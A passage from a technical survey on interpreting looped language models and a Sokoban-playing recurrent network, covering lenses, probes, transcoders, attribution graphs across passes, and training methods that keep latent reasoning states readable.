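Sesodia and colleagues use this to explain why Lu and colleagues found so little sign of steps in Huginn. Lu and colleagues used lenses and trained no probes, and Huginn was trained with a varying number of passes, so it had no fixed number over which to spread its steps. Both explanations are plausible. Sesodia and colleagues also raise a third possibility, that ordinary text rarely makes a staircase useful to a model.

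### Edits to Ouro and Huginn

Wang and Reid intervened on pretrained models without training them for a particular task. The Jacobian lens gives a direction d in the state for each word, and they used these directions to add a concept, remove it or exchange it for another:

add: h + αd

remove: h − (h · d)d

In Ouro, each pass tends to rebuild the original content, so Wang and Reid had to repeat an edit on every remaining pass. In Huginn, an edit affected only about the next two passes, and editing just the last few passes worked as well as editing all of them. They also intervened on the encoded prompt, which enters on every pass, and found that Huginn keeps a concept available by recomputing it from the prompt. The effect of editing the state fades because the edit doesn't change the encoded prompt.

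The two models also responded differently to new content. In one experiment, Wang and Reid redirected concepts that Huginn had computed itself, and the change appeared in its output in 98% of cases. When they injected a concept from outside, Huginn's output never named it in 97 attempts, while Ouro's sometimes did. They attribute the difference to Ouro's training, which required a usable prediction after every pass. That is a reasonable guess, but the models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to confirm it.

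A failed edit is also weak evidence that a concept doesn't matter. In one test, removing one direction had no effect, but removing ten did. In a pretrained language model, an edit can fail because it is made on the wrong pass, doesn't last long enough or covers too little of the state.

### A network that plans in Sokoban

The most complete account of reasoning over repeated passes comes from research on a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, not a language model. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced a recurrent network that plays Sokoban well after learning only from rewards, without any built-in model of the game. Before each move, the network makes three passes through the same three layers. Papers on the network call each pass a tick.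 The network's state carries over from one move to the next, and it receives the current board again on every pass.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether the network plans ahead. The network's state is a grid, with 32 numbers per layer for each square of the board. They trained linear probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it, with "never" as a possible answer to each. Probes given only the 32 numbers at one square did almost as well as probes also given those at the neighbouring squares, and both did far better than probes trained on the board itself. The network therefore stores its plan for each square in the numbers at that square.

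The probe outputs form routes from boxes to targets when drawn on the board. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the network extends several routes at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Sometimes it starts a direct route, meets an obstacle and replaces the route with a longer one. Bush and colleagues also made the player stand still for five moves, which gave the network 15 extra passes. Averaged over 1,000 levels, the plan decoded by the probes became better at predicting the player's later moves over these passes.

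To test whether the network follows this plan, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route. The network normally takes the short one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the direction for the first move of the long route to the square where that route begins. An intervention counted as a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route. The table gives success rates in percent. The control used random probes scaled to a similar size.

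| Layer | Player's route | Random control | Box's route | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The edit meets the same standard as those in the chain experiments, because it produces a particular alternative instead of just making the player worse. The random controls varied widely, so the gap between them and the edit is uncertain for boxes in the first layer. Bush and colleagues also reapplied the "never" part of the edit before every move, so the test doesn't show that a single edit would last.

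The network also gives itself more passes. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that the network sometimes walks in a circle early in a level and returns to where it started. On these moves, a measure of plan accuracy improved by 0.96% per move, compared with 0.60% on others, and the plan grew faster too. Forcing the network to wait before it moves also made it less likely to place the nearest boxes first and fail the level as a result.

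### The kernels that extend the plan

Probes show that the network has a plan but not how it builds one. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found the mechanism in the weights. They labeled 75 of the network's 96 channels, each of which holds one number per square. Many of the labeled channels each correspond to one direction of movement. If the "push right" channel is active at a square, the network plans to push a box right from there. Researchers can therefore read the plan directly from the channels, without a probe.

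Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the 59 channels with route information had stored from earlier moves, and the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen route channels reduced it by 41.3%. They also edited the channels directly to make the network choose a different move. Edits to the box channels worked in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for edits along probe directions. For the player's own movement, channel edits worked in 53.2% of cases and probe edits in 20.7%. They attribute these gaps to the probes, which had also picked up channels that merely correlate with the plan.

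The layers are convolutions, which update each square from its neighbours using a small grid of weights called a kernel. The same kernel applies at every square and on every pass. For a single row of the board, and leaving out the network's gates, the update of the "push right" channel R works roughly like this:

R_new(x) = R(x) + a R(x − 1) + b R(x + 1) + input(x)

The weight a extends a route to the right, b extends it to the left, and the input is positive next to boxes and targets. With a box on square 1 and a target on square 5, the last push moves the box from square 4 to square 5. Activity begins at squares 1 and 4, and one pass later it spreads to squares 2 and 3, which completes the route. Other kernels pass activity from one direction's channel to another, which lets a route turn a corner. These kernels are weaker, so the route turns mainly when it can't continue straight.

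At walls and other places where a route has to stop, the input is negative. The same kernels then carry the negative values back along the route and erase its last few steps, so another route can grow. Taufeeque and colleagues call this a form of backtracking. If two routes leave the same square, their channels suppress each other until only the stronger route remains. When the researchers removed the weights that link "push down" and "push right", both routes stayed active.

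The network favors short routes because routes grow by only a few squares on each pass, so a shorter one usually connects first and suppresses the rest. Taufeeque and colleagues could not find route length recorded in the channels, and they used this timing to make the network choose the longer of two routes.

The researchers also used their account to predict the effect of changing the weights. The network had trained on 10-by-10 boards. Multiplying the extension kernels by 1.4 helped it sustain longer routes, and it then solved a 40-by-40 level. Weight tying makes it hard to confine an edit to one pass, but here the researchers wanted the same change on every pass. They analysed one network in detail and found the same kinds of kernel in four others. Their account is still partial because 21 channels have no clear meaning.

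### What language models lack

Three things made the Sokoban network easier to explain than Huginn or Ouro. Its state has the same layout as the board, so researchers know where to look for each square's plan. The rules also suggest what a plan has to contain, and researchers can check a proposed concept against the moves the network later makes. Finally, the network is small enough for people to inspect every channel.

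A language model's state has positions too, but they correspond to tokens, and an intermediate result may not be stored at the token it concerns. In Liang and colleagues' tasks, one model stored its results at a closing marker and the other spread them along the chain. Outside such tasks, researchers often can't predict what a patch should do. Probes trained on guesses can pick up correlated information, as they did even in Sokoban.

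A convolution kernel always moves information between the same neighbouring squares, so its weights show where information goes on every input and every pass. More research would not give language models this advantage, because where attention reads from depends on the current state. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, changing the state was enough to make the same heads read from a different place. An equally general account of a looped language model would therefore have to explain how each pass produces the state that directs attention on the next.

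## Feature dictionaries and attribution graphs across passes

Attribution graphs are researchers' most general tool for showing how one computation leads to the next. They rely on transcoders, which are sparse substitutes for MLPs. Two related tools are the sparse autoencoder, whose features reconstruct a state instead of predicting an MLP's output, and the crosscoder, which reconstructs states from several layers at once. No one appears to have published transcoders, sparse autoencoders or crosscoders for Huginn or Ouro, so attribution graphs for these models are still only a proposal.

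Wang and Reid came closest to a dictionary for either model by describing each state as a sum of up to 25 directions from the Jacobian lens. Each direction stands for one vocabulary token, so the direction for "Italy" has the same label on every pass. But this dictionary contains only single-token concepts, and it doesn't approximate what any MLP computes, so it can't supply the edges of an attribution graph. A simpler way of reading the same lens picked out substantially different tokens.

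Inkling 2 Mini, a looped language model with open weights, came out in November 2026. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) has a section on mechanistic interpretability and announces a research version that can run different numbers of passes. According to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026), 12 of the model's 24 layers run three times for each token, which gives it 48 virtual layers. Its attribution graphs would therefore be smaller than Huginn's.

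### What the graph would contain

Each node needs a pass number as well as a layer, a position and a feature. Wang and Reid number Huginn's virtual layers so that layer i of the repeated group on pass k is 2 + 4k + i, counting both from 0. A feature in the group's second layer that is active on passes 4 and 5 would be two nodes, at virtual layers 19 and 23. Each virtual layer also needs its own frozen attention patterns and error nodes. If 100 features are active in each MLP at each position, a 20-token prompt gives 136,000 feature nodes over 16 passes. An ordinary 68-layer model would have as many, but fewer would be repeats of the same feature.

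An attribution graph for Huginn also needs edges from the encoded prompt into every pass. When Wang and Reid swapped in the encoding of a prompt that differed by one word partway through a run, the answer changed to the new prompt's answer in all 30 tests, even when the swap covered only the last four of 16 passes. When they removed the encoded prompt from pass 8 onwards, the expected answer fell from a median rank of 11 to 2,749 within one pass, and then to chance. A graph in which the prompt feeds only the first pass would therefore miss most of what determines the answer.

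These results also affect which pass researchers should trace from. If Huginn keeps recomputing an answer from the prompt, a graph traced back from the last pass will mostly show how late passes maintain that answer. To see how the answer formed, researchers should instead trace from the pass where it first became the top choice.

Merging a feature's nodes across passes could make the graph easier to read. But if a feature raises another feature's activation on pass 3 and lowers it by the same amount on pass 7, the merged edge is zero. Merging can also create cycles and hide the order of events, so each merged node should record the passes on which its feature was active.

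### A working precedent in image generation

The nearest working example is *DifFRACT*, in which Mazur and colleagues traced circuits in FLUX.1[schnell]. This image generator starts from random noise and runs the same transformer four times, removing some of the noise each time. It processes the image and the text prompt in two streams, which have separate MLPs and exchange information through attention. The researchers trained 32 transcoders, one for each stream in each of 16 layers, and each transcoder has 49,152 features.

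| Measure | Image stream | Text stream |
|---|---|---|
| Features active at each position | 82–605 | 23–394 |
| Variation in the MLP's output that the transcoder misses | 4–30% | 0.1–1.1% |
| Share of a traced feature's input that other features explain | 46% | 84% |

Mazur and colleagues attribute the text stream's lower error to simpler processing. Padding may also contribute, since every prompt is padded to 512 positions and most of the text examples come from the padding. For the image stream, error nodes account for another 30% of a traced feature's input, so those graphs leave a lot unexplained.

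To test the transcoders together, they used them in place of all 32 MLPs at every step, without correcting the errors. The final images, compared in the model's internal format, had an average cosine similarity of 0.78 to the originals. They kept their overall composition but lost fine detail.

The graphs changed greatly from step to step. Across 20 traced features, the text stream's share of the influence fell from 89.9% on the first step to 5.4% on the last, which suggests that editing text features should work only in the early steps. Suppressing the text features for "cat" on the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of images, while suppressing them on the last two removed it from none. The labellers did not know which edit had produced each image. Earlier research had found that the prompt matters mainly at the start, so this result confirms the method more than it reveals anything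 new.

A comparison with simpler methods was less favourable. FLUX often draws objects in their usual colour even if the prompt asks for another, so a prompt for a white stop sign may produce a red one. Mazur and colleagues suppressed the feature for red together with three others, which they chose either from the graph or because they tended to be active alongside the red feature. Suppressing the features chosen from the graph gave the requested colour in 82.1% of images, compared with 76.7% for those chosen by co-activation, a difference that was not statistically significant. It also destroyed the object less often (13.8% against 21.7%), but this gap shrank to 2.5 points when a vision-language model did the labelling.

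Each of these graphs covers a single denoising step and treats the current noisy image as an input. None has edges from one step to the next, which a graph of a looped language model would need most. FLUX passes only a partly finished image between steps and rebuilds its hidden states from that image and the prompt. A person can look at this image but not at Huginn's hidden state. FLUX also receives the step number as an input, while Huginn and Ouro receive no pass number.

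### Separate or shared dictionaries

Researchers could train separate transcoders for each pass or share them across passes, with or without the pass number as an input. Because the passes use the same weights, a perfect transcoder would not need the pass number. But a real one is accurate only on inputs similar to those it was trained on, and the kinds of input can change between passes.

| | Separate for each pass | Shared | Shared, with pass number |
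|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoders for Inkling 2 Mini | 48 | 24 | 24 |
| Transcoders for Ouro-1.4B | 96 | 24 | 24 |
| Transcoders for Huginn with 32 passes | 132 | 8 | 8 |
| Following a feature over time | Requires matching | Direct | Direct, but its trigger can change |
| States that drift | Each transcoder adapts | Errors may grow | Partly adapts |
| More passes than in training | No transcoder available | Works if states stay similar | Unfamiliar pass numbers |

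Separate transcoders would take a lot of memory and compute. If each transcoder for Huginn had 16 times as many features as the hidden state has dimensions, as in *DifFRACT*, it would have about 0.9 billion parameters. All 132 would have about 118 billion, compared with 7 billion for eight shared ones and 3.5 billion for Huginn itself.

Matching features between separate dictionaries is also difficult. In ordinary models, Li found that an attribution graph lost much of its content when transferred to autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. In *RESAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) write that separate autoencoders for each layer may each use features to represent the same information as it moves through the layers, and that swapping in more than one of them can have effects that tests on single layers don't predict. The duplication would probably be worse once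 the state has settled, because successive passes then produce almost the same state.

Sharing one feature dictionary across passes avoids the matching problem, and measurements by Wang and Reid suggest that it could work. In Ouro, a layer's average effects on the end of its own pass had a cosine similarity of 0.885 between passes, compared with 0.555 for random pairs. But when they measured effects on the final output, runs of the same layer were no more alike than other pairs. A shared feature could therefore keep the same meaning within each pass while its influence on the answer changes, so researchers would need to measure that influence separately for each pass.

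A shared dictionary could still be inaccurate if representations drift between passes. *Looping Beyond Twice* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied looped mixture-of-experts models, where a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, and found that the variance of the hidden state grew with every pass and the representations drifted. A transcoder trained to minimise squared error would then mainly fit the late passes, where the activations are largest. The paper's solution includes a different router for each pass, so the MLP layer as a whole no longer computes the same function on every pass. Inkling 2 Mini is also a mixture-of-experts model, so a transcoder for it would have to account for the choice of experts.

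Huginn has a different imbalance. If a state settles after 10 of 32 passes, about two-thirds of its training examples are near-copies of its final value. A shared transcoder could then have a low average error but perform badly on the early passes, where any reasoning steps must occur. Researchers should therefore sample early passes more often and report the error for each pass.

The best evidence for including the pass number comes from Mazur and colleagues, who retrained some transcoders without the step number. This made almost no difference in the image stream, but in the text stream, one layer's error doubled and another layer needed 109 active features instead of 23 to reach the same error. Including the pass number may help less in looped language models, because FLUX uses the step number to rescale the inputs to its MLPs, and Huginn and Ouro have no equivalent.

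The pass number can also change what a feature responds to. In *DifFRACT*, the step number sets a scale sₜ and a shift cₜ for the transcoder's input x. If feature i has reading direction fᵢ and bias bᵢ, its activation is

zᵢ = ReLU(fᵢ · (x ⊙ (1 + sₜ) + cₜ) + bᵢ)

where ⊙ multiplies vectors entry by entry. Rearranging gives

zᵢ = ReLU((fᵢ ⊙ (1 + sₜ)) · x + fᵢ · cₜ + bᵢ)

The feature therefore has a different reading direction and threshold on each step, but it always writes in the same direction. On a looped model, researchers could compare the reading directions to check whether a label given to the feature on pass 3 still fits it on pass 9.

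A crosscoder would take all the passes together. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes crosscoders that use one set of features for several layers of an ordinary model. With passes in place of layers, the equations would be

z = ReLU(Σₜ Eₜhₜ + b)

ĥₜ = Dₜz + dₜ

where Eₜ reads the state on pass t, Dₜ reconstructs it, and b and dₜ are constants. The size of a feature's column in Dₜ shows how strongly it appears on each pass. However, z depends on every pass, so information from pass 16 can affect the reconstruction of pass 2. A crosscoder could show which patterns recur, but it could not establish which came first. Reading only one pass may not solve this. *SharedSAE* (2026) reports that earlier dictionaries shared between models were less accurate when only one of the models selected the features.

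*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) offers another option, in which each feature learns how much of its activation to carry from one token to the next:

sₜ = λsₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ)aₜ

Here aₜ is the new activation, sₜ is the stored activation, and λ is a number learned for each feature. The same equation could apply from pass to pass. But a high λ would not prove that the model stores a concept, since Huginn can keep a concept active by recomputing it from the prompt.

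### Attribution through a settled loop

If a state settles, researchers can calculate the prompt's total influence on it without tracing every pass. The fixed point satisfies h* = F(h*, e), so a small change de in the encoded prompt must change both sides equally:

dh* = (∂F/∂h) dh* + (∂F/∂e) de

Solving for the change in the fixed point gives

dh*/de = (I − ∂F/∂h)⁻¹ ∂F/∂e

where I is the identity matrix and the derivatives are taken at h*. This method is called implicit differentiation. In the earlier scalar example, each pass halves the state and adds b, so ∂F/∂h is 0.5 and ∂F/∂b is 1. The formula gives 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2, which is correct because the fixed point is 2b.

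If the spectral radius of J = ∂F/∂h is below 1, the inverse (I − J)⁻¹ equals the sum I + J + J² + …, where each successive term carries the influence through one more pass. In the scalar example, 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. Researchers can add up these terms without storing J, which would have over 11 billion entries for a 20-token prompt in Huginn. Ten terms are enough when the spectral radius is 0.5, but at 0.99, even 32 terms would miss over 70% of the slowest-fading influence.

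Some practical evidence suggests that gradients near a fixed point are useful. In *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II*, Ma (2026) calculated reinforcement-learning updates from saved states, which was twice as fast as going back through all the passes. Ma used these updates to train the model rather than to explain its answers, but they rely on the same principle that the path matters less as states get closer to fixed points.

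The formula does not work for a model that hasn't settled. The table shows how much the state changes when b rises by 1 on every pass.

| Share of the state kept each pass | Change after 4 passes | Change after 16 passes | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.875 | 2.000 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 3.439 | 8.147 | 10 |
| 1 | 4 | 16 | Undefined |

Researchers need the unrolled graph for Ouro, because its state keeps drifting over its four passes and the formula could be badly wrong. Ouro also has no input injection, so ∂F/∂e is zero. Its prompt enters through the starting state, which the formula leaves out, so the formula would give the prompt zero influence even if the state settled.

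Even for a settled model, the total influence hides the order of events. Suppose A stands for the intermediate result in (9 + 8) × 2 and B for the final result, and e is a change in the prompt. Two models could update them differently:

Model 1: A ← e, B ← A

Model 2: A ← e, B ← e

Both models settle with A and B equal to e, so the formula gives an influence of 1 on each result in both. But in model 1, B changes one pass after A and depends on it, while in model 2 they change together. The Jacobian for a single pass shows the link from A to B in model 1, so it is worth examining as well as the total.

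The single-pass Jacobian at the fixed point still leaves out the path the state took to get there. If a model first favours "fish" and then settles on "echinoderm", the Jacobian may not show the abandoned answer. When there are several fixed points, the formula describes small shifts in the one the state reached, but not why the early passes led to that one. Explaining the early passes requires an unrolled graph, even in Huginn.

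### How errors build up

Error nodes make a graph reproduce the model's output on the traced prompt, even if the transcoder is poor. The transcoder's errors affect the output only when it replaces the MLP and its output feeds into later passes. Near a fixed point, the MLP receives almost the same input on each pass, so the transcoder tends to repeat the same error. If each pass keeps 90% of the state, identical errors would build up to ten times the size of one error, while independent random errors would typically build up to only about 2.3 times.

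A transcoder can also change how quickly the loop settles, and where. Suppose the real model keeps 90% of its state on each pass and adds b, but the version with the transcoder keeps 95%. At the real fixed point, the error in one pass is only 5% of the state, but the fixed point moves from 10b to 20b. If the modified version kept 101%, it would never settle. A transcoder for a looped model therefore has to match both the MLP's output and how that output responds to small changes in the input.

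The rule for selecting features also matters. In the ordinary models Li studied, removing one feature often changed which features were selected at the next layer. When the autoencoders kept a fixed number of features, those that entered or left the selection accounted for 73 to 84% of the total squared change in activations. In a pair of autoencoders that kept every positive feature (the ReLU rule), they accounted for only 5%. This favours the ReLU rule for looped models, where the selection can change again on each pass, but the evidence comes from that single pair.

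Later passes may not repair these errors. In their small looped puzzle solvers, Li and colleagues found that mistakes from an early pass were hard for later passes to correct. Replacing the MLP on one pass and running the original model for the rest would show whether Huginn or Ouro recovers better.

### Testing a graph against known steps

The best place to start is a small looped model whose steps researchers already know. In the chain-following model that Liang and colleagues studied, pass 5 applies the sixth relation to the fifth entity. A correct graph should show features for that entity and that relation feeding a feature for the sixth entity. Researchers could then use the graph to predict which features would change, on which passes, and what the final answer would become if they replaced the fifth entity. They could test the prediction by running the original model with that replacement.

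This model would also show the limits of frozen attention. Liang and colleagues found that marking a relation as already used moves attention to the next relation. With attention frozen, a graph would keep using the previous relation and predict the wrong entity.

The test should score predictions of both the features and the answer, because one can improve while the other gets worse. Li corrected an attribution graph for features that enter or leave the selection, which reduced its typical error in predicting feature activations from 74% to 12%. But the corrected activations were worse at predicting how an edit changed the model's choice of verb form.

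Researchers should also make the same edit on the wrong pass, and compare features chosen from the graph with features that are merely active at the same time. A dictionary with nearly random directions would be another useful control. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that such dictionaries score almost as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. If one of them predicted the effects of the edits equally well, the accuracy of the predictions could not be attributed to the trained features.

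## Training intermediate states to stay readable

Probes, lenses and transcoders interpret a model after it has been trained. Developers can instead add a training loss or change the loop so that intermediate states decode into words. These changes have often raised accuracy too, but a state can decode into the right words without the model using them.

### A prediction loss after every pass

The simplest method is to apply a next-token loss on every pass, as Ouro does. This needs no extra data and adds one vocabulary readout per pass during training. If a learned gate weights the losses, as in Ouro, some passes can get very little training. *Looped Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes a fix that gives each of R passes a weight of at least ε/R, where ε is a small constant. The speech-recognition model in *Test-Time Compute Scaling for ASR with Depth-Conditioned Looped Transformers* (2026)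 applies the loss only every few passes, because a loss on every pass encourages each one to behave as a complete recogniser.

If the next token is the answer to (9 + 8) × 2, the loss rewards every pass for predicting 34, even if no pass ever shows the intermediate result, 17. Developers who know the intermediate steps can set a different target for each pass, but Wu and colleagues found that this also changes which steps a pass can be steered to take.

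Sharma and Vu (2026), in *Dense Supervision Is Not Enough*, asked which properties of the state a loss on every pass controls. Most models normalise the state before they predict a token, so doubling the state leaves the prediction unchanged. If s is the size of the state and u its direction, then

norm(su) = u

F(su) = su + b(u)

The first line means that the prediction, and therefore its loss, depends only on u. In the second line, a pass adds an update b(u) to the whole state, so s carries over and can grow. Losses on later passes depend on s indirectly, but only weakly once s is large. An update of length 1 at right angles to the state turns a state of length 10 by about 6 degrees, and a state of length 1,000 by about 0.06 degrees.

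To test this, Sharma and Vu trained models with 44 and 129 million parameters to run four passes, without normalising the state between passes. They varied where the loss applied and whether the readout normalised the state. The table shows results for the larger models, where lower perplexity means better prediction.

| Loss | Readout | Size of final state | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last pass | Normalised | 5,997 | 4.88 |
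| Every pass | Normalised | 56,051 | 5.35 |
| Last pass | Raw | 24 | 4.92 |
| Every pass | Raw | 77 | 4.92 |
| Every pass, plus a penalty on size | Normalised | 22 | 4.91 |

With a normalised readout, adding a loss to every pass made the state even larger. The penalty fixed this without changing the readout, which is good evidence that the missing training signal was the cause. Sharma and Vu also measured the share of the gradient at the readout that would change the state's size. It was around 10⁻⁸ with normalised readouts and 10⁻² with raw ones.

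The drift also matters for interpretability because it made later passes less useful. In a separate evaluation, the model with a normalised readout and a loss on every pass had a perplexity of 4.98 after one pass and 4.97 after four, so its state was readable after every pass but the last three barely improved its predictions. With the size penalty, perplexity improved from 4.67 to 4.53 over the four passes.

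Sharma and Vu then tested whether the models used this growth in size to make predictions. After each later pass, they reset every token's state to the size it had after the first. In every model they tested this way, the average loss rose by at most 0.0055, so the models hardly used the growth, which training had left unconstrained. Ouro normalises its state between passes, which removes size from the loop, so it should avoid this problem.

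### Rebuilding each written step from a latent token

Latent-token models usually learn from written solutions, which provide a target for each intermediate step. *SIM-CoT* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used these targets to fix a training failure. Coconut's accuracy collapsed to 12.5% when the number of latent tokens increased from four to five. The latent tokens had become nearly identical, and they decoded mostly to numbers, with almost no operators such as + or −.

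SIM-CoT adds a second language model, the decoder, which receives only the k-th latent token zₖ and has to write out the k-th step:

L = λ₁ Σₖ −log p(stepₖ | zₖ) + λ₂ L_answer

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ balance the two losses. The gradient of the first term flows back through the decoder and the latent token into the main model. Wei and colleagues discard the decoder after training, so answering takes no more compute than before. Training is more demanding because it needs the second model and solutions already divided into steps.

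On grade-school word problems, SIM-CoT raised the accuracy of the GPT-2 version of Coconut from 36.6% to 44.8%, above the 42.7% of a model that writes out its steps. The gains over CODI were smaller: 0.6 points with GPT-2 and 1.5 to 3.4 points with Llama models of one to eight billion parameters.

Researchers can keep the decoder and use it to read the latent tokens, but its output may include information that the latent tokens don't contain. During training, the decoder sees the earlier tokens of a step when it predicts the next one. If the step is 3 × 400 = 1200, the decoder already has "3 × 400 =" when it reaches the result, so it can do the multiplication itself. The latent token has to supply the operands and the operator, but it may not contain 1200. Wei and colleagues also found that decoders with three or eight billion parameters slightly lowered the accuracy of a one-billion-parameter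 model, possibly because a stronger decoder can fill in more of what the latent token lacks.

### Supervising latent positions directly

*Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026) removed the need for a decoder. Its model, LOTUS, places six blocks of 25 latent positions between the question and the answer and refines all 150 positions in parallel over six passes. During training, the model's own output layer has to predict the written solution from these positions after the last pass, with the j-th token of step i at position j of block i. A separate loss trains the answer. When LOTUS answers a question, it never converts the latent positions into text, and the answer tokens get their information from the hidden vectors through attention.

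The table gives accuracy on GSM8K in percent.

| Base model | Written steps | CODI | CODI with SIM-CoT | LOTUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 42.7 | 42.0 | 42.6 | 44.1 |
| Llama 1B | 58.4 | 52.7 | 56.1 | 57.3 |
| Llama 3B | 71.5 | 60.8 | 62.3 | 70.0 |

At three billion parameters, LOTUS is nearly as accurate as written reasoning and reasons in 133 milliseconds instead of 339. When the training solutions were full sentences, the two were about equally accurate, and LOTUS was almost seven times faster. Like SIM-CoT, it needs written solutions for training. Six blocks are enough for 99% of GSM8K problems, but longer solutions need some written steps. Fan and colleagues tested only mathematics.

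Without the loss on the written steps, the 3B model's accuracy fell to 63.3%. Applying that loss during the loop instead of after it gave 68.2%, so making earlier passes readable seems to have lowered accuracy by about two points. That difference is small, since LOTUS varied by 0.9 points between training runs.

The output layer ranked the correct token first at 70.9% of the supervised positions, compared with 9.4% in a model trained only on answers and 9.1% in one trained only on the written steps. Fan and colleagues explain the last result by saying that the answer loss makes the blocks fit together, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the loss on the steps directly rewards what this test measures. The steps-only training run may simply have failed.

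LOTUS develops all six blocks over the same six passes, so the third block could settle before the second. The blocks therefore don't record the order of the computation, even though they look like a chain of thought. The step loss also applies only after the last pass, which leaves the earlier passes as unconstrained as Huginn's.

### Feeding the decoded token back into the loop

A state can be readable and still be useless to the next pass. Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) showed this in *DiscoLoop* with questions that combine two facts, such as "Alice's son is Bob" and "Bob's wife is Carol". They trained a small two-pass model on facts about two separate sets of 500 invented entities, but on combined questions about only the first set.

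After the first pass, the output layer gave the linking entity, such as Bob, a probability of essentially 1 for both sets. Yet the model answered only 71.1% of new questions about the first set and 8.3% about the second. Fu and colleagues traced the failure to the format of the state. Its cosine similarity to Bob's ordinary token vector was only about 0.3, and the layers had learned to look up facts from token vectors. Without any retraining, they moved the state towards the vector of its own top token:

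h ← (1 − α)h + α norm(W[b])

Here b is the top token and W[b] is its vector. Accuracy on the second set rose to 25.9% with α = 0.1 and approached 100% on both sets with α near 0.5.

DiscoLoop builds this correction into the model. Between passes, it adds an average of all the token vectors, weighted by the probabilities p_v that the output layer gives them:

h ← h + α norm(Σ_v p_v W[v])

The method needs no written steps or extra loss. A learned gate can set α for each token, which adds one vector and one number to the parameters. Each pass needs an additional vocabulary readout. DiscoLoop was almost perfect on both sets of entities. In ordinary pretraining at 440 million parameters, it averaged 50.5 on seven benchmarks, compared with 49.3 for a plain loop.

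The result on combined facts may be fragile. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (2026) re-implemented DiscoLoop and tested it on a different artificial language. It correctly answered about 5% of questions about the first kind of entity and none about the second, much like a plain loop. Fu and colleagues did not specify their model size or training settings for these tasks, so different settings could explain the failure.

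### Computation outside the readout

The main objection to all these methods is that a state can satisfy a loss on its readout while keeping important computation where the readout barely reflects it. The loss rewards a high score for the target token, so a change that affects only the scores of very unlikely tokens barely alters it. But the next pass works on the whole state and could use that change. State size in Sharma and Vu's models is an extreme case because it had no effect on the readout. In Fu and colleagues' plain loop, the linking entity decoded with near certainty, but its token vector had a cosine similarity of only 0.3 with the state, which means that about a tenth of the state's squared length lay along that vector.

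One reply is that none of these losses rewards hiding anything, and models often store results in a readable form without being trained to. In *Structural Process Supervision for Latent Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), training matched latent tokens to a teacher's internal states, without target words. On a problem about sheep, the logit lens still showed the intermediate results 80 and 160. But this is one of a few chosen examples, and the teacher had learned from written solutions.

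Step supervision raises LOTUS's accuracy from 63.3 to 70.0%, which defenders can cite as evidence that it changes something the answer depends on. But it could do this by teaching the model better general features, without making the answer depend on the decoded words. Fan and colleagues read the latent positions in their analysis but did not edit them to see whether the answer changed.

A more direct reply is that models trained this way rely more on their latent tokens. Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, compared Coconut and CODI with SIM-CoT and CoLaR, which trains each latent token to match the average of several written tokens. They added noise to the latent tokens that was far larger than the tokens themselves. On arithmetic, Coconut and CODI kept the most accuracy, which suggests they relied on latent tokens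 the least. On the logic task ProsQA, only CoLaR got much worse. SIM-CoT was largely unaffected, so it made little use of its latent tokens on that task, even though its training had required each one to decode into a reasoning step.

Cui and colleagues also found that stronger supervision involved a trade-off, leaving latent tokens with fewer alternative next steps. Passing their noise test is more informative than failing it, because a model that fails may only be reacting to an unnatural input.

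*What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) tested four models that produce latent tokens while reasoning about an image. For every model, at least one uninformative replacement for these tokens, such as zeros or tokens from an unrelated image, left accuracy roughly unchanged. The paper proposes hiding the relevant part of the image from the input during training to encourage the model to use its latent tokens. Training a text model with parts of the question hidden could similarly encourage it to use its latent tokens, but not necessarily the part of them that people can read.

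### Testing whether the readable part is used

Swapping whole states can't separate the effects of the readable and unreadable parts, because it moves both together, but it can show which latent tokens affect the answer. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* used pairs of short problems with the same last input but different intermediate values, and copied CODI's states from one problem to the other. Copying the first latent token made the model give the source problem's answer in 80.1% of cases, copying the second did so in 71.5%, and copying the fifth did so in 0.5%. Any test of a readout should therefore cover each latent token or pass separately.

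A better test changes one part of the state and leaves the rest unchanged. In the earlier puzzle problem, Carmen spends 30 minutes on crosswords and 40 on sudokus, for a total of 70. Suppose a model's latent tokens decode to 30 and 40.

| Change to the state | Result if the readable part is used | Result if it is decorative |
|---|---|---|
| Edit only the readable part, so that 30 decodes as 20 | The answer becomes 60 | The answer stays 70 |
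| Keep the readable part and take the rest from another problem | The answer stays 70 | The answer changes |
| Replace the state with the vectors of its decoded tokens | The answer stays 70 | The answer is often wrong |

As with other patches, a changed answer in the middle test counts only if it matches the answer predicted from the other problem's values. Sharma and Vu's size reset is a simple version of this test for a single unreadable property.

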